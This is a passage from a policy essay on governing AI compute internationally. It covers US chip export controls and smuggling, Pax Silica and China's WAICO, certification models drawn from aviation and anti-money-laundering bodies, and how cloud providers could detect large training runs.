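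The rule relies on suppliers and data centres to check their customers. If a foreign data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that its supplier knows of a violation. Suppliers and data centres must look beyond the direct customer because, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a firm that trains models for a restricted company. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

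Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS considers them likely places for diversion. American companies operating in these five countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total number of countries subject to licensing at about 45, though most applications for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) carry a presumption of approval. Commerce has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This would penalise states, which the earlier controls mostly avoided.

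A court could still strike down part of the rule. BIS used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

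### Smuggled chips and dummy servers

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one place, 140,000 could complete almost five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once in 100 days, while 10,000 would need about 290 days for one run. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so the real capacity for a single large run is lower.

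In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 they charged three people with ties to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The indictment alleges that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive people checking that the real ones were still there. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, and a court has yet to test the allegation. The same method could deceive inspectors for any register of chips if they count servers without checking what is inside.

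Both cases came to light after the alleged shipments. A buyer can use a smuggled chip the day it arrives, so a conviction two years later punishes the smuggler but doesn't take away the compute. The American government also had few people to look for smuggling, with a single export control officer covering South-East Asia in 2025. The new limits on renting may make enforcement harder, since a Chinese developer that loses legal access to a Malaysian data centre has more reason to buy smuggled chips.

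### What Pax Silica members have agreed to

The United States has been building a coalition alongside its chip controls. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI's supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. VOA (2026) names Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the first to sign with the United States, while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories. Others followed, and the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

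That membership covers almost every narrow point in the supply chain. If these governments wanted to ration chips together, they could probably do so.

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but they make no firm promises. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating on enforcement of their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own. The European Commission has confirmed that the text is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times.

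Pax Silica also has a different purpose from a safety regime. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, told the Hudson Institute that the United States had to win the AI race in innovation, market share and supply chains, and presented the group as the American answer on supply chains. Members therefore hope for more compute and for more secure production and shipping.

On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the document, which defines two things members should protect. The first is sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such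 as ports, power supplies and data networks.

The members call this protection a shared endeavour and plan five working groups, including one on security. Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The Financial Times reported, according to Mint, that the signatories had agreed to draw up a joint list of critical technologies. The signed text contains only the two broad definitions, so any such list will depend on the working groups.

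Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, A News reported. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still listed ten signatories, but its dateline is 17 November, so it doesn't show whether the Europeans signed. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* reports that the Commission had objected to vague definitions and to possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. It adds that a broad definition with rules to follow later could leave European governments coordinating restrictions without any guarantee of access in return.

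Of Krasner's four elements, Pax Silica has shared principles and the beginnings of norms, but no rule that a member could break and no procedure for judging a breach. It also has no penalties or inspectors. The nearest thing to verification is a proposed American project of up to $50 million to check cargo records, starting in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times found no evidence by mid-November that anyone had received the money. Neither declaration limits what members may train. The chip controls, by contrast, have detailed rules and real penalties, but one government makes the decisions.

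The chip controls and Pax Silica overlapped awkwardly in Singapore's case. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as an "aligned partner" on 15 November, and the next day BIS named it as a diversion risk whose chip imports would need American licences. A CoCom member could have objected to such a decision.

When reporters asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and predicts that their own companies will lose markets. The State Department has said it does not mean to isolate any country. Some members seem to agree. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that Australia and Singapore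 both discussed AI cooperation with China within days of signing.

### Treasury, Commerce and Nvidia

American chip policy is hard to explain as the work of a single actor. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it described the November rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

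They had already disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and has faced scrutiny over whether Nvidia chips went to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist and Commerce had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Bessent later played down the dispute, saying all officials were carrying out the president's instructions. A former official had also attributed the withdrawal of the March draft to divisions within the administration.

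Nvidia earned about 13% of its revenue from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and it lobbied for permission to keep selling there. It argued that bans would give the market to Chinese rivals such as Huawei and that the United States would lose the developers who build on Nvidia's software. That argument may be right, but Nvidia would have a commercial reason to make it even if it were wrong. The 25% charge on H200 sales also gives the US government a financial interest in approving exports.

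These divisions make American promises less valuable to partners. A Dutch government that has kept ASML from selling machines to China may ask why it should accept the lost sales while Washington approves H200 sales. As Mastanduno argued about CoCom, a country that makes exceptions for its own companies has a harder time leading an embargo. Foreign governments also cannot tell which American agency will write the next rule. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, has shifted several times since 2022 without foreign negotiators taking part.

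The main limits on China's access to the best chips have lasted since 2022 under presidents of both parties, and Congress has mostly wanted them tighter. Divided government has affected how many exceptions there are and who gets them, but it has not made enforcement impossible.

### Exclusion with and without a way back

The chip controls set no conditions that China could meet, because they apply according to where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that published every training run and admitted foreign inspectors would still need a licence, while an American company may train a model of any size. The controls can slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits on training.

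Chip controls give a target country a reason to make its own chips. Suppose that foreign chips are worth 10 a year to the country and that accepting safety rules would cost it 4 a year. Its own industry would cost 30 to build and supply chips worth 5 a year. If foreigners refuse to sell to it no matter what it does, it builds the industry, because gaining 50 − 30 = 20 over ten years is better than nothing. If it can buy foreign chips by accepting the rules, it accepts, because it gains 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 over the same period.

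The offer has to come early and be believable. Once the country has spent the 30, its own chips bring 5 a year at no further cost, compared with 6 a year for accepting the rules. If its chips improve until they bring more than 6, the country no longer gains by accepting. And if it expects the supplier to cut it off after three years, when it would be too late to start building, accepting the rules is worth only 18, so it builds its own chips from the beginning.

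China's response to the H200 fits this pattern. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the chip as China tried to build its own supply, and that China was probably many years behind (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Orders may also have been low because of the security conditions that the United States attached to the sales, or because of Beijing's instructions to buy domestic chips. China began subsidising its chipmakers on a large scale in 2014, well before the controls, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

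The controls on chips and on chipmaking machines also work against each other. The chip ban gives Chinese firms more reason to make their own chips, while the machine ban makes that harder. The controls can gain time if the second effect is stronger, and the lack of ASML's best machines has kept Chinese factories behind TSMC. That time would be more valuable if governments used it to negotiate limits that China could accept.

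China can also retaliate. The Standard, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China, the excluded state, won a relaxation of American controls without accepting any limit on its AI.

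Countries without a chip industry have behaved differently. Saudi Arabia gave the United States government assurances in order to buy advanced chips. The Vanguard USA reported that, shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These countries could improve their access by changing their conduct, and to some extent they did. The evidence is thin, since Malaysia had only promised disclosure, but it suggests that withholding chips secures more concessions from buyers who can regain access by making them.

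Haydn Belfield's proposed chip treaty is based on that principle. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, states could import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier training to a standard that an international AI agency had certified. The agreement would use the existing export controls but change the reason for refusing a sale.

| | CoCom | American controls in 2026 | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
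| Who decides on a sale | All members, any of which can object | The United States, with Dutch and Japanese controls on their own machines | Suppliers bound by a treaty, following an agency's certification |
| Who goes without | The Soviet bloc and China | Mainly companies from China and other restricted countries | States without certified rules on frontier training |
| How exclusion ends | Members change the lists or agree to exceptions | Washington grants a licence or changes its policy | The state adopts the rules and obtains certification |
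| Limits on members' own training | None | None | Yes, under each member's certified rules |

Belfield's proposal would give China a reason to accept limits and would also bind American developers. But it would be much harder to enforce against the United States than against a country that only buys chips. If American rules failed certification, Taiwan would have to stop delivering American-designed chips to American customers, even though it depends on the United States for its defence. South Korea and Japan, which also rely on American protection, would face a similar choice over memory and equipment.

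China would have to believe that certification would give it access to chips. Within a year, the United States banned the H20, permitted it again and then offered the H200. A treaty that left licensing to Washington would carry the same risk of reversal. Suppliers could reduce that risk by delivering agreed quantities in advance or by giving the international agency, rather than the US government, the power to suspend sales. Either would require the United States to give up control that it has so far declined to share even with its allies.

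## Membership open to all states: certified jurisdictions and China's WAICO

Haydn Belfield's proposed treaty would let a state earn access to chips by passing an outside check of its rules on frontier training. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a check could work. A proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, meaning a state's laws and the officials who enforce them, while national regulators would oversee companies. Any state could apply, but only those that passed would keep full access to the market for AI.

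China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open in a looser sense. It has no known entrance test, and its founders have announced no rules on AI training.

### From a standard to a closed market

The IAIO would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, each state would have to license any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, any company that trains with more than a set amount of compute, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in about 29 days.

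Auditors would then check that each state had put the standards into law and that its regulator could enforce them. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, which would save it the cost of a specialised agency, but the country would still impose any penalties.

A state that failed the audit would lose trade. Certified states would pass laws against importing products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

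In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt these trade bans to get its own certificate. This would discourage free riding on enforcement, because a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would put its own certificate at risk. But the United States would be as hard to punish as under Belfield's treaty. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, the stricter version could collapse, and perhaps the whole agreement with it.

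The import ban would be harder to apply than the export ban, because customs officers can count chips but cannot tell from a finished car or medicine which AI system helped design it.

Foreign auditors would examine the regulator without entering the developer's laboratory. This protects trade secrets and eases the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, but each government would then have to trust its rivals' regulators. Bad regulators might be harder to identify than in aviation, where a crash can expose them, because a secret training run might stay hidden until someone used the model.

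The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a certified state could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry without losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first because companies did most of the frontier work and arms control is slow.

### Aircraft, ships and banks

The organisations that inspired this design have little power of their own. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states supervise aviation and publishes the results, and national authorities decide how to respond. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and foreign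 ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short.

ICAO also helps states pass its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

According to Trager and colleagues, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of the decline. Governments also want safe flights for their own citizens, so ICAO requires little that they would not choose anyway. A limit on training runs would require more of them. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in aviation and partly conflicting ones in AI.

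The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a better test, because it has pushed governments to pass laws that many of them had been slow to pass. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. But it and its regional partners assess countries worldwide, including non-members. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they have agreed to fix them, and the worst cases on a "black list".

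Banks do most of the punishing, without any foreign government having to vote for sanctions. A bank that handles money from a listed country is more likely to be fined for helping criminals, so it asks for more documents, charges more or drops the customer. Companies in the listed country then find it slower and more expensive to borrow or to pay foreign suppliers, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform.

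The political scientist Julia Morse tested this explanation in a 2019 article. She found that after a new listing procedure began in 2010, listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard sooner than other countries did. Thailand, for example, went onto the more serious list in February 2012, passed a law on terrorist financing early in 2013 and came off the list that June. Morse also found that international banks had moved money away from listed countries, which suggests that the lists worked through markets as well as embarrassment. By the FATF's count, 55 of the 68 countries it had publicly named by October 2018 had made the required reforms.

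Listed countries had more to fix than others and were under direct diplomatic pressure, so it is hard to isolate how much of the effect came from the banks. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, but Olga Balakina and others had earlier found no clear effect on bank flows.

Laws are also easier to change than behaviour. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. An AI certificate would have the same weakness, because auditors can check a licensing law much faster than they can find out whether anyone trains models without a licence.

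The FATF's record is discouraging for compute in two ways. First, its lists have worked best on countries that needed foreign banks. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years, partly because sanctions had already cut them off from most of the financial system. China, which is building its own chip industry, would have less to lose from a bad audit than Thailand did. Second, the FATF has been lenient with its most powerful member. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but the FATF never listed it. An AI organisation that was as lenient with the leading developer's home state would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

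### WAICO has members and aims

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes Malaysia, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal. The Chinese news site National Business Daily reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37.

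The WAICO agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

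Members' duties are much less clear. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no training limits, inspections or penalties. While WAICO was still a proposal, a Chinese official, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

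WAICO could not ration the best chips because its 37 members do not include the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or any of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. It may appeal to some members as a way to find a second supplier. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members, are among the five countries that the American government named in November as likely places for chip diversion.

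### Shared values or an open door

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's design with those of 14 other AI institutions and agreements shortly before the signing. They distinguished two kinds of membership. Like-minded bodies, such as the Global Partnership on AI launched in 2020 by mostly advanced economies, admit only states that already share a commitment to democracy and human rights. This makes the bodies more cohesive but limits their size. WAICO requires only that members be sovereign states, so it can admit more of them, but its commitments are vaguer as a result.

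To see whether this division ran through the whole field, the researchers coded each body's public documents. They recorded what a state needs in order to join and rated the breadth of membership from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They also scored the emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

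Finally, they gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution or agreement | Who can join | Breadth | Orientation | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
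| G7 code of conduct | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | States of one region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese declaration that preceded it combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The finding depends partly on the scoring formula, which adds three principles and subtracts two, so scores can range from −2 to +3. Guey and colleagues scored WAICO from a statement of intent but some of the others from finished legal texts, and did not test whether a second group of coders would agree with them.

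They predicted that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that entry would have no political condition, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership. The signatures confirm the first prediction, and nothing published contradicts the second. The third is also correct, since only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

A values test is a crude way to choose members of a compute regime. It may favour open governments, which Keohane thought made better partners. But it would exclude China, whatever its regulators did, and admit a democracy that had no rules on AI training. Trager and colleagues' audit would examine the rules and their enforcement directly.

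### Ten states at strictness 1, or five at strictness 6

Broad membership tends to weaken rules when every member must accept the same ones. Suppose the strictest training rule that each of ten states would accept ranges from 1 to 10, with one state at each level. The strictest rule all ten would accept is 1, while a rule of 6 would attract five states. WAICO has so far chosen broad membership, and its commitments are shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

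Starting with few members can avoid the trade-off if outsiders have a reason to join later. In a 1998 article, the same three scholars argued that an organisation that begins with its most committed states and admits others gradually will end up with deeper rules than one that begins with everybody. The FATF grew this way. A few rich countries wrote the recommendations and then pressed the rest of the world to adopt them.

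Suppose the five strictest states in the example adopt a rule of 6 and refuse to trade AI products and chips with outsiders. Each member's refusal does enough harm that an outsider would accept half a point more strictness to avoid it.

| Strictness the outsider would accept freely | Members already in | Strictness it would accept to avoid exclusion | Joins at 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
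| 4 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes, barely |
| 1 | 9 | 5.5 | No |

The trade penalty brings nine states under a rule that only five wanted. Without it, the group would have stayed at five. IAIO certification depends on that penalty. Trager and colleagues suggest that the option of a smaller group might also make reluctant states more willing to agree to a broad one.

Which states stay outside the regime matters more than the order in which the others join. If China or the United States stays out, the regime has failed at its main task. Whichever of the two is more reluctant to join is also less likely to accept rules that the other wrote with its allies, so a small founding group would probably need to include both.

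Newcomers can also make the rules harder to tighten. If changes require consensus, a state that joined only to avoid exclusion can block a lower compute threshold, much as Russia has blocked additions to the Wassenaar lists. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals it already covered, and those tighter limits bind every member. A compute regime would need a similar rule from the start, because members with a veto would be unlikely to give it up.

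Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments disappears if members can accept different levels of obligation. Some duties in a compute regime could vary in this way. For example, a country with three small data centres could register its chips without employing model evaluators. The training threshold could not vary much, because developers would move their largest runs to the country with the loosest threshold.

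### When several bodies issue certificates

A single organisation may never be able to set these rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex, in which different institutions assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and protect collective security.

The paper gives three reasons to welcome separate bodies: they can work on several problems at once, each can have the members its problem requires, and some can start without waiting for a treaty. WAICO and the FATF illustrate the second and third points. A body that trains officials in poorer countries benefits from many members, while the countries that make chips could agree on export rules in a much smaller group.

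Carnegie also warns that because nobody coordinates the efforts as a whole, they can leave gaps or contradict one another. Dissatisfied governments can also switch bodies or found their own, which the paper describes as especially likely between the United States and China.

The second danger is serious for enforcement over compute because exclusion works only if excluded states have no alternative. Suppose that in the ten-state example a rival organisation certifies anyone, and trade with its members replaces half of what an excluded state loses. Each refusal to trade then adds a quarter of a point to what a state will accept, instead of half a point. The state at 5 still joins, since it would accept up to 6.25. The state at 4 would accept only up to 5.5, so it stays out, and membership stops at six instead of nine.

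WAICO does not issue certificates, and Chinese chips cannot yet replace the best American ones, so this is a risk for later. Overlap can even strengthen enforcement when the bodies apply a common standard. American aviation officials assess foreign authorities themselves but judge them against ICAO's rules, so an airline cannot escape a bad finding by appealing to different rules. Governments could likewise leave training, research and access to several organisations if the countries supplying chips recognised a single standard for who may buy them.

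## Companies as members, enforcers and subjects of a regime

Governments would sign a compute treaty, but companies design, make, own and run most of the chips it would cover. Classical regime theory counts only states as members and treats a company as something its government controls. Scholars of private authority object that companies and other private bodies also make rules that others follow. In 2014 the political scientist Jessica Green distinguished delegated authority, which private bodies have when states give them a task, from entrepreneurial authority, which they have when they write rules on their own initiative and persuade others to adopt them. A cloud company that checked its customers because a treaty required it would have delegated authority. AI developers that agreed on a safety standard among themselves would be seeking entrepreneurial authority.

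A company can take part in a regime in at least six ways, and often in several at once.

| Role | What the company does | Existing example | Candidates in a compute regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected subject | Declares its activities and admits inspectors | Chemical plants | AI developers, owners of large data centres |
| Intermediary | Checks its customers and reports or refuses them | Banks under money-laundering rules | Cloud providers, chip sellers |
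| Adviser or observer | Gives its views but takes no part in decisions | AI executives at the G7 | Any of them |
| Member without a treaty vote | Helps to write technical standards | Telecommunications companies | Chip designers, cloud providers |
| Voting member | Votes alongside governments | Employers' organisations | Developers, if states agreed |
| Signatory | Makes promises in its own name | Private security companies | AI developers |

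The easiest role to give companies is that of adviser. In 2026, for example, the G7 seated executives of frontier AI companies at the leaders' table in Évian (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026) but gave them no formal power.

### Chemical plants under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts substances that also have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks, for example, but it can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. Only states can join the convention. Each member state must write the convention's bans into its criminal law and pass its companies' declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

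A plant's duties depend on the chemical and the amount. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and above ten tonnes inspectors may visit. Phosgene is a common ingredient of plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A plant must declare phosgene production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspection above 200. Many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because their equipment could make more dangerous ones.

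Before the pandemic, the organisation carried out 241 industrial inspections a year. The convention requires a country to accept no more than 20 inspections a year at its phosgene-type and ordinary organic plants, or three plus 5% of the declared sites if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight a year, and one with 1,000 at most 20. If inspectors chose sites at random, a plant in the larger country would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average.

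Chemical companies helped design this system. Their representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra in 1989, and some companies let governments rehearse inspections in working plants. American manufacturers later urged the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because members would stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. Their association warned that the United States could lose $600 million a year in exports.

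AI developers and data-centre owners could have similar duties, with declarations at a low threshold and inspections at a higher one. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to cover. If 30 sites worldwide could carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 visits a year would cover each one twice. Developers would still have reason to worry about their secrets, and their governments might too. The American law that implements the chemical convention lets officials obtain a warrant when a company refuses inspectors, but also lets the president turn inspectors away on national security grounds.

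### A say in standards, or a vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, admits companies to its technical work as "sector members". A large company pays about 32,000 Swiss francs a year to belong to the branch that sets telecommunications standards. Its engineers can propose texts and chair working groups. Most technical standards pass without a vote if nobody raises a serious objection. Member states have the final say over standards that affect regulation or policy, and only they can vote on treaties, such as the one that divides up the radio spectrum.

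Chip designers could join a compute regime on these terms. They might write the method for counting operations and leave the threshold to governments, but the counting method can change the threshold in practice. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it based on the results. If the attempts took half of a run's operations and the engineers writing the method decided not to count them, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a threshold of 10²⁶. Governments would need their own specialists to notice such a choice.

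The International Labour Organization (ILO) goes further and gives private groups votes. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote independently, and a new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 members sent full delegations and everyone voted, a convention would need 499 of the 748 votes. Governments would have only 374. Governments and workers together would have 561, enough to pass a convention even if every employer delegate voted against it. The employers could block it if 63 government delegates joined them.

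Employers have used this power. In 2005 a convention on work in the fishing industry fell one vote short of a quorum after most of them abstained, and the conference did not adopt it until 2007. In 2012 the employers refused to agree on the list of countries whose conduct the conference would examine, so it examined none that year.

The ILO also has safeguards that would be hard to copy in a compute regime. Employers vote through national organisations, so a large company gets no vote of its own. Workers have as many delegates as employers and usually want stricter rules. AI developers have no comparable organised opponent. Governments could give seats to consumer or safety groups, but they would have to decide whom those groups represented. In the ILO, a conference vote also creates no obligation for a state until its government ratifies the convention.

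### Rules that companies sign themselves

Companies can also accept rules directly. In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad. The following year 17 states restated the law that applies to private security companies in war, and in 2010 the Swiss government brought the industry together to sign a code of conduct. Fifty-eight companies signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by 2013. Signing demanded little of them in practice because nobody was yet checking whether they complied. When an association opened in 2013 to monitor the code, 135 companies joined as founding members.

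The association's board has twelve seats, split equally among companies, governments and civil society organisations. The association certifies and monitors its members, hears complaints and can suspend or expel a company. Expulsion is a real penalty where customers require membership. The US State Department made membership a condition of bidding for its main contract to guard diplomats, and Switzerland requires it of companies that provide security abroad from Swiss territory.

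An AI code could work the same way if governments or large business customers bought models only from members. The threat of losing those sales would be weaker for a developer that earned most of its money from individual consumers.

### What a cloud provider can infer from the bill

Cloud companies are well placed to act as intermediaries, because they control the machines and can cut off a customer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain how a provider could estimate how much compute a customer uses without reading the customer's code or data.

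The provider starts with its billing records, which give the number of chips, their type and the hours of use. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At their full rated speed, the chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations, so no training run on them during that period could have used more. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵. The provider can use these records alone to calculate the upper limit for each customer and pick out the few worth a closer look.

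Such estimates need consistent assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. At the rated speed used here, roughly 38,000 H100s would be enough, so a provider that looked only for clusters of at least 60,000 would miss some reportable runs.

The provider can narrow the estimate with measurements from the machines. Counters inside the chips record how much work they do, and the provider can also track power use and traffic to the chips' memory. Network records show which machines exchange data and so are probably working on the same job. A frontier training run in 2024 typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular data exchanges among them and little traffic to the internet. The provider could compare its measurements with the customer's description of the job. If the job looked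 like a large training run, the provider could report it to a regulator or withhold the chips until the customer proved it had given notice.

Researchers have trained software to recognise jobs from such measurements. On one public set of more than 3,000 jobs, it distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied and that a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were reportable, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten reportable jobs and about 50 others. More than four fifths of the flags would be false, so the provider would have to investigate before it reported anyone.

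### What it cannot see

These measurements do not show what data a model is learning from or whether its developer ran a safety test. To find out, the provider would need the customer's code and data, which it normally promises not to inspect. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area in which a customer could prove a single fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. As of 2024, such proofs had not had a full trial in commercial data centres.

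A customer could also split a training run across four providers in turn, so that each recorded only 2.5 × 10²⁵ of the 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report the speed of a cluster as well as the total number of operations. Each provider would still see about 29,000 H100s working together for 25 days, which is unusual enough to report. A regulator could connect the four reports only if all the providers, including foreign ones, reported in the same format.

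The signs that distinguish training from ordinary use may also be changing. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of developers' compute, and while the model attempts tasks, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. A classifier built on training runs from 2024 could mistake part of a reinforcement learning run for ordinary use.

The larger gap is that Google and Meta train on their own chips, with no outside provider to monitor them. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes treating the department that runs a company's data centres as a separate provider, but the company would still be checking itself. Public inspectors would have to monitor these companies the way cloud providers monitor their customers.

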